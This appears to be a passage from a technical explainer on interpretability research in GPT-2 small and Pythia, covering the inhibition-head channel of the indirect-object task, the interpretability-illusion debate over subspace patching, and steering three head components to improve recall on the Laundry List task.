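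They also added the finished component to the weights of head 6.6 at earlier checkpoints. This strengthened inhibition, and subtracting the component weakened it. Adding the component could help only if the model at those checkpoints already gave it useful input and later heads already responded to its output. Some of the surrounding circuit therefore seems to have been in place before head 6.6 had finished learning its role.

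Pythia-160m is still a very small model, but there is some indirect evidence that larger ones suppress the repeated name too. Chen and colleagues traced the score for the repeated name back to its two mentions in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the first mention received 26.2% of the credit and the second 1.5%. In the largest, the figures were 33.9% and −29.3%, so the second mention counted against the name. The first mention received more credit in all five models. This is what one would expect if the models use the second mention as a cue to avoid the name, but it doesn't show that they do so through inhibition heads, let alone through single components.

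### From one known component to the rest of the circuit

One known channel can help find others. Merullo and colleagues started from 7.9.6 and looked for earlier heads that write along the direction it reads, and later heads whose queries read the direction it writes. This picked out many heads in the names circuit that had not stood out when scored against the whole of head 7.9.

They say in one place that this found almost the full circuit and in another that it found a large chunk of it. The second description seems safer, since they judged by eye which heads stood out and gave no figures for how many they found or missed. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed such figures, but only for measures that treat each head as a whole, so we can't use those figures to compare the component score with the projection kernel.

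The search needs a starting point, although it needs no text or activations. Merullo and colleagues already knew from path patching that head 7.9 was an inhibition head, and which other heads to look for. Finding a circuit for an unfamiliar behaviour would be harder, because one would have to choose a starting component without knowing what any component does.

A more open-ended search started from mover head 9.9 and took the best-matching component of every earlier head. Four heads that nobody had previously linked to copying had high scores, through the components 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. Head 6.2's scores were spread more evenly over its components than those of the other three heads.

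To see what these heads do, Merullo and colleagues looked at web text in which each head gave at least half its attention to a single token. Head 6.2's attention was too diffuse to interpret this way. The patterns for 6.1 and 6.7 somewhat resembled those of inhibition heads, but with a weaker preference for earlier items in a list.

### Head 8.3

Component 8.3.0 had the highest score against 9.9 and was the most interesting of the four. In web text, head 8.3 often attends to an earlier word that could plausibly come next. For example, in "to give him some money and to allow", it attends from "allow" back to "him".

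Merullo and colleagues first ruled out two simpler explanations. Head 8.3 scored 0% on a test of whether a head copies the token it attends to, while head 9.9 scored 100%, so 8.3 isn't a mover head. Head 8.3 also doesn't behave like an inhibition head on the names task, where deleting 8.3.0 had almost no effect on the inhibition score.

They then tested whether head 8.3 picks out relevant words. They built 84 pairs of short contexts in which a noun either did or didn't suit a later verb, such as "I see the pork. I am eating" and the same context with "drinking". Head 8.3 gave the noun about 35% of its attention when it suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. The difference is large, but the test used only nine verbs and their typical objects.

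The evidence that 8.3 passes this on to 9.9 is much weaker. Merullo and colleagues took passages of web text in which 8.3 was highly active and added −1,000 times the output direction of 8.3.0 to the stream. (The minus sign is arbitrary, because flipping the sign of both of a component's directions leaves the component unchanged.) If 8.3.0 controls where 9.9 attends, this should make 9.9 attend more to the word that 8.3 attends to. Its average attention to that word rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect was inconsistent across passages. It was also small for such a large intervention, given that they never scaled an inhibition component by more than 100 in their experiments with lists.

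They suggest that phrases of several tokens may partly explain this. In "the corridor", 8.3 attends to "corridor", but 9.9 would have to attend to "the" to copy the phrase from its beginning. That could explain why attention to the exact word is a poor measure. Alternatively, much of the high score may come from shifting every token's attention score equally, which has no effect.

Head 8.3 doesn't seem to contribute much, at least on names prompts. Chen and colleagues list the five heads outside layer 0 that supply the most credit to the mover heads, and 8.3 isn't among them. The list includes 8.6, with 1.5% of the credit, and four heads in layer 1. When no name was repeated, 8.6's share fell by 59%, while none of the layer 1 heads lost more than 38%. The component score ranks 8.3.0 above 8.6.2, but 8.6 is the head that responds to the repeated name.

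## What the signal says: which position to avoid

In the names task, the signal from an inhibition head to mover head 9.9 seems to be mainly about order. It shifts the mover head's attention away from either the first or the second name, whatever the names are. The most direct evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues, who set the signal by hand and watched where 9.9 attended. Such interventions can mislead, and the test they ran to address this leaves part of the model's behaviour unexplained.

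### One signed number

A component has a single output direction, *b*. When inhibition head 8.10 attends to the second "John", its component 8.10.1 adds this vector to the stream at "to":

```
m × b,   where   m = s × (u · aᵀ)
```

As before, *s* is the component's strength, *a* is its input direction, and *u* is the average of the stream vectors that the head attends to. The text affects *m* but not *b*, so everything the component can write lies on one line through the origin. It can pass on only the size and sign of *m*.

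A single number can still select a name. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the stream vectors at the first and second name. Leaving aside the rescaling and the division by 8, the component changes the gap between their attention scores by

```
m × (b · QK · (y₁ − y₂)ᵀ)
```

If the factor in brackets is positive, a positive *m* shifts attention towards the first name and a negative *m* shifts it towards the second. For this to work with any pair of names, the factor must have the same sign for "John and Mary" as for "Mary and John". The mover head's keys must therefore reflect the names' order as well as their identity.

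### Setting the number by hand

Merullo and colleagues used 200 names sentences. The repeated name came first in 100 of them ("John and Mary ... John") and second in the other 100 ("Mary and John ... John"). They replaced the output of one inhibition head with a multiple of a component's output direction, tried a range of multiples, and measured the inhibition score of head 9.9. Because this fixes the inhibition head's output, its attention has no effect and it can't pass any information about the sentence to head 9.9.

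This is what happened with 8.10.1:

| Multiple of the output direction | Repeated name comes first | Repeated name comes second | Name that 9.9 attends to less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Inhibition score rises | Inhibition score falls | The first |
| Positive | Inhibition score falls | Inhibition score rises | The second |

The inhibition score compares the correct name with the repeated one. If the component's signal had been "avoid the repeated name", a given multiple would have moved the score the same way in both kinds of sentence. It moved the score in opposite ways, so the signal is about position. (Which position goes with the minus sign is again arbitrary.)

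Scaling one component of one head was enough to switch 9.9's attention to the other name. Neither randomly chosen heads nor components outside the channel had this effect. Component 8.3.0, which matches 9.9 better than any other component in the model, changed the inhibition score somewhat but didn't let Merullo and colleagues choose between the two positions.

The head may never write these multiples itself, so the experiment shows how 9.9 responds to the direction but not that the model normally uses it. Two other results are evidence that it does. In ordinary runs, the components' outputs fall on opposite sides of zero for the two name orders. And when Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-matching component of each inhibition head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3, whereas it fell to 0.04 when they kept only the strongest component of each head. The matched components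 can therefore produce a little under half of the usual effect by themselves.

Some of the remainder may be a different signal. Wang and colleagues found that the inhibition heads pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated name. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls these the position signal and the token signal, and treats them as separate variables. The scaling experiment is good evidence that components like 8.10.1 carry position, but it doesn't rule out a token signal along other directions.

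### Writing a false duplicate

Merullo and colleagues also intervened one step earlier, on the channel from duplicate token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads. They moved diagonally in the plane spanned by the output directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, and added the resulting vector to the stream at one of the two names in the opening clause, just before the inhibition heads read it. Adding or removing duplicate information at a name in this way changed which name head 9.9 avoided.

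In an ordinary run, the relevant signal is at the second "John", and the inhibition heads hardly attend to the opening clause, so the experiment puts a familiar signal in an unusual place. It shows that the inhibition heads respond to the signal wherever it appears, but it doesn't closely reproduce what the model does when a name is really repeated. Moving diagonally changes both coordinates together, which amounts to moving along a single direction, so the result is compatible with the suggestion that this channel has only one dimension for 7.9.6.

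### How a patch can mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing an activation along a chosen direction can alter the model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use. This is a general objection to experiments that make such changes. They studied *subspace patching*, which measures how far along a direction the activation lies on one sentence and moves the activation on another sentence to the same point along that direction, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged.

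Their smallest example is a network with one input, *x*, and three hidden units:

```
h1 = x,   h2 = 0,   h3 = x
output = (0 × h1) + (2 × h2) + (1 × h3) = x
```

The network copies its input to its output through h3. The output does not depend on h1, which is *causally disconnected*. The output would change if h2 changed, but h2 is zero on every input, which makes it *dormant*.

Now run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1).

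- Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as one would expect.
- Patching h1 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
- Patching h2 changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.
- Patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5.

In the last case, the two runs differ only in h1, but the patch spreads this difference over h1 and h2, and the output responds to h2. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

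To look for it in GPT-2 small, they patched between names sentences that differ only in the order of the two names, aiming to make the model give the repeated name instead of the correct one. They used two measures:

- The *fractional logit difference decrease* (FLDD) is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that the patch removes. If the logit gap between the correct and repeated names is 4 before the patch and 1 after it, the FLDD is 75%. At 100% the model is indifferent between the names, at 200% its preference has fully reversed, and a negative value means that the patch strengthened the original preference.
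- *Interchange accuracy* is the share of patches after which the model's top prediction is the repeated name.

They then trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to switch the model's answer. (An MLP is the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in each layer. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers of the stream.) This MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads but contributes little to the task. Patching along the trained direction still gave an FLDD of 46.7%.

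The output matrix discards at least three quarters of the dimensions of the MLP's activations. The FLDD fell to 13.5% when Makelov and colleagues removed the discarded part of the trained direction, and it was −8% when they patched the entire MLP. The effect therefore depended on a part of the direction that cannot by itself influence the output, as in the small network. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good reason to doubt that the original direction reveals anything the MLP had learned.

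### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see the so-called illusions as real facts about how a network arranges its representations. A network's activations on different inputs will usually differ partly in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful description of a signal can include such directions.

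Wu and colleagues make the point with the same small network by applying the test to h3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of h3 lies in a direction that doesn't affect the output, since raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed this part, patching from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject h3 as the carrier of the signal.

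This result depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling what remains of h3 after the removal, which is shorter than length one. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. With that rescaling, the output is 5 and h3 passes, but so does the misleading direction between h1 and h2. Without it, both fail, the misleading direction with an output of 2.6. The small network therefore can't show that the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden units swaps the roles of the directions. They think it is meaningful in a real model, where a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different parts, such as an MLP and the stream.

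The other disagreement is about what counts as success. Patching along the trained MLP direction had an interchange accuracy of only 4.2%, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can have a substantial FLDD without changing any answers. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that interchange accuracy is too strict a test for one part of a model. Four heads write the position signal, and patching one of several contributors might shift the logit difference substantially without ever changing the answer.

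I think both points about the measures are right, so it helps to report the measures together. The dispute also seems to have been fairly amicable, since Geiger is a coauthor of the 2024 conference version of the Makelov paper.

### Testing the inhibition channel

Merullo and colleagues knew of this objection, so they patched the directions of the inhibition channel between matched sentences and reported both measures. This is how their result compares with those of Makelov and colleagues:

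| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP of layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The inhibition channel (Merullo and colleagues) | 97.5% | 35% |
| A gradient direction in the stream after layer 8 | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole stream at "to" after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A trained direction in the stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |

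Merullo and colleagues compare their result with the first and fourth rows, and conclude that their directions are a primary mechanism for selecting the name. The first row is a weak comparison, because it comes from a part of the model that does little in this task. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction in the fourth row from the gradient of the mover heads' attention scores. They didn't train it on the model's answers, although Merullo and colleagues describe it as the result of directly optimising a vector for the task. The direction that Makelov and colleagues did train is in the last row, and it does much better than the inhibition channel. The channel still achieves most of the gradient direction's effect, using the weights alone.

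An FLDD of 97.5% means that the patch removes almost all of the model's preference for the correct name, but on average doesn't replace it with a preference for the other one. In about two thirds of cases, the model doesn't switch to the repeated name. There are several possible reasons:

- The token signal may be pulling the other way. If the matched sentences repeat the same name in a different position, a patch that changes only the position signal leaves "avoid John" in place.
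- Other components and heads may carry some of the position signal.
- A third word may come out on top. Interchange accuracy counts this as a failure even if the model now prefers the repeated name to the correct one.

The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but Wu and colleagues have evidence for the second. They trained a single direction to carry the position signal at various points in GPT-2 small. It reached an interchange accuracy of about 48% in the combined output of the layer 8 heads, but 0% in any one of those heads and less than 20% in 8.6 and 8.10 together. Leaving out either of these two still did more damage than leaving out any other head in the layer. These results are compatible with one component being able to switch 9.9's attention, because 9.9 is only one of the heads that determine the answer, and Merullo and colleagues could scale that component as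 far as they liked.

The illusion seems unlikely to explain the channel. Replacing the whole MLP of layer 8 does almost nothing to help the patch succeed, whereas replacing the whole output of an inhibition head does shift the mover heads' attention. Makelov and colleagues also consider the residual stream a safer place to patch, since everything earlier layers pass on at "to" has to go through it. Their trained stream direction kept most of its effect (an FLDD of 127.5%) after they removed the part the mover heads' queries can't read. The inhibition heads were also the only heads whose output along this direction differed between the two name orders. This supports a position signal along roughly one direction, which they found without the SVD.

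### What 9.9 receives in each name order

More recent evidence comes from unpatched runs of the model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) took one sentence at a time and traced which earlier outputs caused each head to attend where it did. They built 3,000 names sentences, half in each name order and spread over 15 wordings, and grouped the resulting circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made little difference.

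They then chose the most typical circuit for each order and compared the signals reaching each head. Many were similar, but the signals reaching the query side of head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. We would expect this if the two orders use opposite signs of the same channel. On the key side, the similarity was close to zero.

Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe the signals. For the sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it labelled the signal from 8.6 to 9.9 "second item in a parallel pair". Four other heads write a signal with the same label at "Kelly", and 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the two signals match. Franco and colleagues describe this as 8.6 suppressing "Jack". Favouring the second item has the same effect on 9.9's attention as avoiding the first.

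The passages that most strongly activate this signal support the interpretation that it is about position. They include the "2" in "IRS-1 and IRS-2" and code that handles *x* and then *y*, and have nothing to do with people's names. But the label is only a language model's summary of a few examples, and Franco and colleagues call such labels suggestive rather than conclusive.

When the correct name comes first, the labels were more generic, such as "structural or sequence-completing token", rather than a matching "first item" signal. The labelling may have worked less well there. But the grouping of circuits is based on which connections a sentence uses, regardless of their sign, so the clean split between the two name orders suggests that GPT-2 small also uses somewhat different connections for each. The difference between the orders is therefore probably more than a single signed number.

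Other models didn't show the same split. Circuits in Pythia-160m grouped mainly by wording, and those in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, didn't group clearly by either. This is consistent with the finding that component 6.6.2 in Pythia-160m takes opposite signs for the two name positions, because a grouping that ignores signs would miss the difference in sign.

### Lists in ordinary text

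The inhibition heads are also active outside the names task. Merullo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and looked at passages where these heads attended strongly to an earlier token. The heads were mostly active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. When the next item is due in a list such as "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already mentioned.

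Merullo and colleagues argue that here, as in the names task, the inhibition heads stop the model from copying something it has already used. That is plausible, but their evidence is a selection of passages with high attention. Attention shows what the inhibition heads read, but not whether the mover heads then avoid those items. A list can also have many more than two items, while the sign of one number can distinguish only two positions.

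## Steering the channel to repair recall from longer lists

One inhibition component can direct mover head 9.9 to the first or last item of a list, but not to the items in between. Merullo and colleagues found that setting three components together can direct it to most positions in a short list. When they set the three according to the right answer's position, GPT-2 small's accuracy on a list task rose from 64% to 86% with three items, and to about 51% with eight. Because they had to supply that position themselves, the gain shows how far one can steer the mover head, not that the model got better at working out the answer.

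### The Laundry List task

The names task has only two candidates, so Merullo and colleagues designed a task that needs the same kind of inhibition with any number of them. Each prompt lists N objects to buy and then repeats N − 1 of them in shuffled order. The model has to supply the one that's left. Here is a prompt in this format with four objects:

> Tonight, when I go to the store, I will buy a cup, a leash, a banana, and a puzzle. First, I will get the banana, the puzzle, the cup, and then the

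The right continuation is "leash". An induction head can't solve the task just by continuing a pattern it has already seen, because the second list is in a different order from the first.

There are 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20, or 4,500 in total. The objects come from a pool of 22 everyday things, including "pencil", "mug", "necklace" and "steak", and the openings of the two sentences vary a little. With 20 objects, a prompt leaves out only two of the 22, so the longest prompts differ mainly in the order of the objects.

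GPT-2 small gets 64% of the prompts right with three objects and about 51% with four, and does worse as the lists get longer. Guessing among the listed objects would score 33% and 25%. The model also has a strong bias towards the last object in the first list. In one example, the list is a plate, a pear, a pen and a textbook. GPT-2 small correctly answers "textbook" when the second sentence leaves out the textbook, but it also wrongly answers "textbook" when the second sentence leaves out the plate instead.

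Because of this bias, the overall accuracy overstates how well the model can do the task. Suppose the missing object is equally often in each position, and the model is always right when it's last. An overall accuracy of 64% with three objects would mean only 46% accuracy when the missing object is first or second. With four objects, 51% overall would mean about 35% for the first three positions. The real figures depend on how strong the bias is, and the reported accuracies pool all positions.

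The inhibition heads are highly active in this task, and they attend to all the repeated objects just before the answer. The failures therefore aren't simply due to inactive inhibition heads.

### Larger models and newer list problems

In 2024, Merullo and colleagues also ran the task on two families of larger models, Pythia and Meta's OPT, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. All of them got worse as the number of objects grew, but the larger ones declined more slowly. The largest Pythia model did well up to about 10 objects.

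These curves are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2022 and 2023 and were small even then. Merullo and colleagues were careful not to rule out scaling as a solution. They expected larger models to develop mechanisms with more capacity, and left open whether these would resemble the one in GPT-2 small.

*The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models still struggle to locate the last few items in a list, even though they give the list's length accurately without counting through it step by step. GPT-2 small fails differently, by favoring the last item when it should choose another. But the 2026 result suggests that a model can keep track of how many items there are and still have trouble using their positions.

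### Why one component reaches only the ends

When Merullo and colleagues scaled a single component on lists of three or more objects, mover head 9.9 attended mostly to the first or the last. The objects in between behaved like a single point that the component couldn't split up. (They compare this with an earlier finding that language models tend to neglect information in the middle of a long context.)

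The algebra of attention scores makes this result unsurprising. Suppose the component writes *m* times its output direction *b* at the final "the". Leaving aside the mover head's query bias and any effect that arrives through other parts of the model, the score for item *i* is proportional to

```
cᵢ + m × gᵢ,   where   gᵢ = b · QK · yᵢᵀ
```

Here *c*ᵢ is the contribution of everything else in the stream at "the", and *y*ᵢ is the stream at item *i*. Layer normalization divides all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is highest.

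When *m* is large and positive, the item with the largest *g* wins, and when it is very negative, the item with the smallest *g* wins. If *g* falls steadily along the list, these are the first and last items. A middle item can then win only if *m* is moderate and its *c* gives it an advantage.

For example, three items might have *g* values of 1, 0 and −1. If their *c* values are equal, the middle item never has the highest score. If its *c* is 2 higher than the others', it has the highest score exactly when *m* is between −2 and 2.

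### Mapping three components

Merullo and colleagues therefore set three components at once, one from each of the inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They left out head 7.3, partly because three dimensions are easier to draw than four.

The three components are 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and almost certainly 8.10.1, although the paper prints 8.6.10 here instead of 8.10.1. The paper describes the three as the top inhibition components, and elsewhere it lists 8.10.1 as one of these. It uses 8.6.10 only as a control in the names task. The plot of a single component's effect on lists is also for head 8.10.

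The mapping experiment works like this:

1. Choose a list length.
2. Choose a multiple for each of the three output directions, from −100 to 100 in steps of 10.
3. Replace the outputs of the three heads with these multiples, and run all the prompts of that length.
4. Record which list position receives the most attention from 9.9 on average, and colour the point accordingly.
5. Repeat for every combination of multiples.

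Each direction has 21 possible multiples, so there are 9,261 combinations. Each map used 250 prompts per combination, or about 2.3 million runs of the model, and took around 12 hours on one GPU. Merullo and colleagues made maps for lists of 3 to 10 objects and for lists of 20.

The maps are surprisingly orderly. One large region directs head 9.9 to the first object, and another directs it to the last. Each additional object gets a wedge between these two regions, though not every wedge is visible in the drawings. As lists grow, the wedges for the middle objects crowd into a small part of the space, and at around 9 or 10 objects they start to break into pieces.

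The main discussion describes this break-up as the point where the structure begins to fail, but the caption to the full set of maps describes the space as very well structured except for artefacts at 8 and 10 objects.

### What the wedges mean

Wedges are less remarkable than they look. With three components, the score for an item becomes

```
cᵢ + m₁ × gᵢ₁ + m₂ × gᵢ₂ + m₃ × gᵢ₃
```

Two items tie where their expressions are equal, which in this simplified picture is always on a flat surface. Far from the centre of the map, the *c* values hardly matter, so the winner depends almost entirely on the ratios of the three multiples. The regions therefore widen outwards from near the centre. For a single prompt, almost any three directions that affect the items' scores differently would produce similar regions.

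The regions remain after averaging over 250 prompts. The same object appears in different places in different prompts, so averaging would largely remove the regions if head 9.9's keys reflected only which object they came from. The keys must also reflect the object's place in the list, in more detail than the distinction between first and second that the names task needs.

A map for three unrelated components would also help show whether the inhibition components are special in this respect. Merullo and colleagues report controls of this kind for the names task, but not for the three-dimensional maps.

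The break-up of the wedges is harder to explain, because in the simplified picture each item's region is in one piece for any single prompt, however long the list is. The fragments must come from something the picture leaves out, such as averaging over prompts whose boundaries differ, or the response of other parts of the model. Some may also be a product of the grid, since a wedge narrower than the gap between grid points will show up as scattered dots even if it's connected. A finer grid over the middle of the map would help settle this.

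### The capacity explanation

Merullo and colleagues attribute the model's trouble with long lists partly to the size of these regions. When more objects "crowd" the limited space (the abstract's word), each gets a smaller area, and the model is less able to hit the right one.

It is unclear why three dimensions should stop being enough at around 10 objects. Each item *i* can be plotted as the point (*g*ᵢ₁, *g*ᵢ₂, *g*ᵢ₃). If the *c* values are equal, the three multiples can select an item only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. On a straight line, only the two end points are corners, which is why one component can select only the first and last objects. But even in a plane, any number of points can be corners if they lie on a curve such as a circle, so three numbers could in principle select among hundreds of items.

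What shrinks is the margin between neighbours. Suppose the items' points are evenly spaced along half a circle, and the three components together point straight at one of them. Suppose also that with three items, the chosen item's attention score is 5 higher than its neighbour's. If the strength of the signal and the size of the circle stay the same, the margins are:

| Items in the list | Lead over a neighbour's score | Attention relative to that neighbour |
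|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.00 | 148 times |
| 4 | 2.50 | 12 times |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.4 times |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.1 times |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured in GPT-2 small, but they show how a channel can have 20 distinct settings and still be of little use for lists of 20. At that length, the mover head would spread its attention almost evenly over several neighbouring items, and small disturbances from the rest of the residual stream could decide which item receives the most attention.

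A stronger signal would help only up to a point. Once the three components dominate the stream, layer normalization keeps further increases from changing the mover head's query much, so the lead over a neighbour approaches a limit.

On this view, recall depends on both how far apart 9.9's keys place neighbouring items and how many directions the inhibition heads use. A map coloured by the most attended item doesn't show this separation, because it looks the same whether that item gets 90% of the attention or only slightly more than the runner-up. A map of that item's lead over the runner-up would test the capacity explanation more directly.

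### Supplying the answer's position

To repair recall, Merullo and colleagues looked up the correct answer's position in the first list and set the three components to a point in the region for that position. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. In general, the altered model did about as well with N objects as the unaltered model did with N/2. The improvement was smaller for the longest lists.

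Anyone who knows the answer's position could score 100% by reading the answer off the list, so it is more useful to compare the 86% accuracy on three-object prompts with 100% than with 64%. Even when the experimenter picked the setting to match the answer, the model got 14% of three-object prompts and about half of eight-object prompts wrong.

There are several reasons why the setting might not be enough:

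- The map describes the average over many prompts, and the best setting for one prompt may not be the best for another.
- The map is for mover head 9.9 only. Heads 9.6 and 10.0 also copy words into the prediction and might respond differently to the same setting.
- Inhibition head 7.3 still runs as usual and may favour a different item.
- Replacing the whole output of three inhibition heads removes everything else they would have written, including any signal about which words, rather than which positions, to avoid.

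The experiment shows that the mover head and the layers after it can often produce the right object if they receive a suitable signal. To show better recall, and not just better control over the mover head, one would have to derive the setting from the prompt without knowing the answer.

The accuracy figures only cover settings that match the correct answer, so it would also be useful to test settings for the wrong position. If the model then output the object at that position, this would be strong evidence that the three components work as a pointer to a place in the list. The maps already suggest something like this for 9.9's attention, since each setting was the same for a set of prompts with different answers.

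### How far to trust the gains

The prompts used to choose the regions probably overlap with those used to score the repair. Merullo and colleagues describe one dataset, ran all of it at every point of the map, and don't describe setting aside separate prompts for the repair.

How much this would inflate the results depends on how they picked the points. With 250 prompts and three objects, each answer position has about 83 prompts, so an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With eight objects, each position has only about 31 prompts, and an accuracy of 51% has a standard error of about 9 points. Picking whichever of 9,261 settings scored best on those 31 prompts could overstate the accuracy considerably. Picking a point well inside a region, using attention alone, would be much safer.

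The gain of 22 points with three objects is probably too large to come from selection alone. The result for eight objects is less secure. Choosing the settings on half of the prompts and scoring them on the other half would remove most of the doubt. Using different objects in the two halves would be better still, since all the prompts draw on the same 22 objects.

Merullo and colleagues also don't compare the range of settings with the sizes of the components' outputs on unaltered list prompts, and they concede that the range may not be the best one. Each output direction has length one, so a multiple of 100 adds a vector of length 100 to the residual stream. If the natural outputs are much smaller, most of the map shows how head 9.9 would respond to signals that never occur in GPT-2 small.

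Large settings also dilute the rest of the stream. Suppose the stream at "the" has length 100 without the three components, which together add a vector of length 100 at right angles to it. Layer normalization then shrinks everything else the mover head reads to about 71% of its previous size. Later layers read the same enlarged stream, so the setting could affect the answer in ways unrelated to 9.9's attention.

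The reported results for the list experiment cover head 9.9's attention and the accuracy of the answer, but not side effects, such as whether the altered model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It could well get worse, since the three heads lose their normal outputs entirely. This isn't a serious objection to the experiment as a study of how the channel works, but "repair" somewhat overstates the result.

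### Edits to activations and edits to weights

The abstract gives a slightly different impression of what the repair involved. In it, Merullo and colleagues write that they can manipulate the model's internal representations, and also edit its weights, to improve performance on the Laundry List task, often by over 20%. (The gain with three objects is 22 percentage points, or a relative improvement of about 34%.)

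The gains they report on lists come from editing activations. They replaced the outputs of three heads while the model was running and did not change its weights. They edited weights, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, only to test inhibition in the names task.

A weight edit is permanent, so it has to work for every prompt without anyone knowing the answer in advance. One could build the list intervention into the weights by replacing the three heads' normal outputs with a constant vector, but each answer position would need a different constant. A model edited to favour the third object would favour it in every list, including those where the answer is the first or the fifth.

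### Crowding or a poor signal

Besides crowding, the failures could come from the inhibition heads sending a signal that lands in the wrong region, even if the regions are large enough. Merullo and colleagues propose both causes. They believe that the model can't move around the space well enough on its own, and that the smaller regions of longer lists make this worse.

With three objects, most of the errors seem to come from what the inhibition heads write to the channel rather than from a lack of room in it. The map has large regions for all three positions, so there is little crowding, yet the unaltered model fails on 36% of prompts. Setting the components to better values lowers the failure rate to 14%.

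Crowding may matter more with eight objects, since about half of the prompts fail even when the setting matches the answer. This doesn't establish that the channel has reached its capacity, because the failures could also come from the other heads, from variation between prompts, or from the loss of whatever else the three inhibition heads would have written.

There is also a simple reason why the signal might get worse as lists grow. A head's attention shares add up to one, so an inhibition head that attends to several repeated objects writes an average of their signals rather than a sum. Suppose the second mentions of four objects would carry the signals −3, −1, 1 and 3, according to the object's place in the first list. If the head attends equally to the three objects that are repeated, it writes:

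| Missing object | Signals averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1, 1, 3 | 1 |
| Second | −3, 1, 3 | 1/3 |
| Third | −3, −1, 3 | −1/3 |
| Fourth | −3, −1, 1 | −1 |

The average still identifies the missing object, but the averages for neighbouring positions are only 2/3 apart, while the original signals were 2 apart. With N objects, averaging divides the difference by N − 1, so it would be half its original size with three objects and a seventh with eight.

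This makes the result sensitive to small errors in attention. If the second object is missing and the head gives 40% of its attention to the first object and 30% to each of the other two, the average is 0 instead of 1/3, which is halfway between the averages for a missing second object and a missing third object. With more objects, the averages are closer together, so smaller errors are enough to confuse them.

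The real signals may not be evenly spaced or combine this simply. But this account fits the observation that the inhibition heads attend to all the repeated objects, and it predicts worse performance on longer lists even if the mover head could distinguish any number of positions. The repair would avoid the problem because the experimenter sets the signal's direction and size directly, without averaging.

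One could test this by running the inhibition heads normally and multiplying their outputs along the three directions by the same factor on every prompt of a given length. If accuracy rose, the heads would already be sending roughly the right signal, but too weakly; otherwise, the signal would more likely be wrong. Amplification would also be closer to a true repair than the original intervention, because it doesn't require knowing the answer.

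The fault might lie even further upstream. For the inhibition heads to point to a particular place in a list, the repeated objects must carry information about where they were first mentioned. *The Position Curse* describes a possible mechanism, based on earlier research, in which the model attaches a running position to each item as it reads the list. A duplicate token head can then match a later mention to the earlier one, and the model can read the position stored there. In GPT-2 small, the directions 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 separate duplicated tokens from others, but that test doesn't show whether they can also distinguish, say, the fourth item from the fifth.

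Models may not have to rely on position alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied a related problem, in which a model reads several groups of linked items and has to retrieve one item given another from its group. For instance, the text might say who owns each of several objects and then ask what one owner has. Earlier work had found that models use the group's position to do this. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that position explains their behaviour well with two or three groups but not with more, and proposes two further mechanisms, which it calls lexical and reflexive.

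This is a different task, so it doesn't show how any model solves the Laundry List task, but it does weaken the inference that a crowded positional channel limits what a model can recall. A larger model might do better on long lists because it has more room for positions, or because it also uses other information. The inhibition heads of GPT-2 small also have a possible alternative to position, since in the names task they signal which name to avoid as well as its position. A signal to avoid "banana", "puzzle" and "cup" wouldn't depend on where those words were in the list.

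## Tracing the signal back from the mover head

One can also look for the channel from the receiving end, by asking why mover head 9.9 attended to "Mary" in one sentence. This means decomposing 9.9's QK matrix instead of an inhibition head's OV matrix, finding the few directions that produced the attention, and checking which earlier heads wrote along them. In GPT-2 small, this identifies inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6. Unlike the composition score, this method accounts for what each head actually writes, but each result applies to only one prompt and depends on several cut-offs.

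Franco and Crovella (2024) developed the first version in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They learned of Merullo and colleagues' similar use of the SVD only after finishing their own work. Two later versions fixed problems especially relevant to inhibition.

### Sixty-four terms in one attention score

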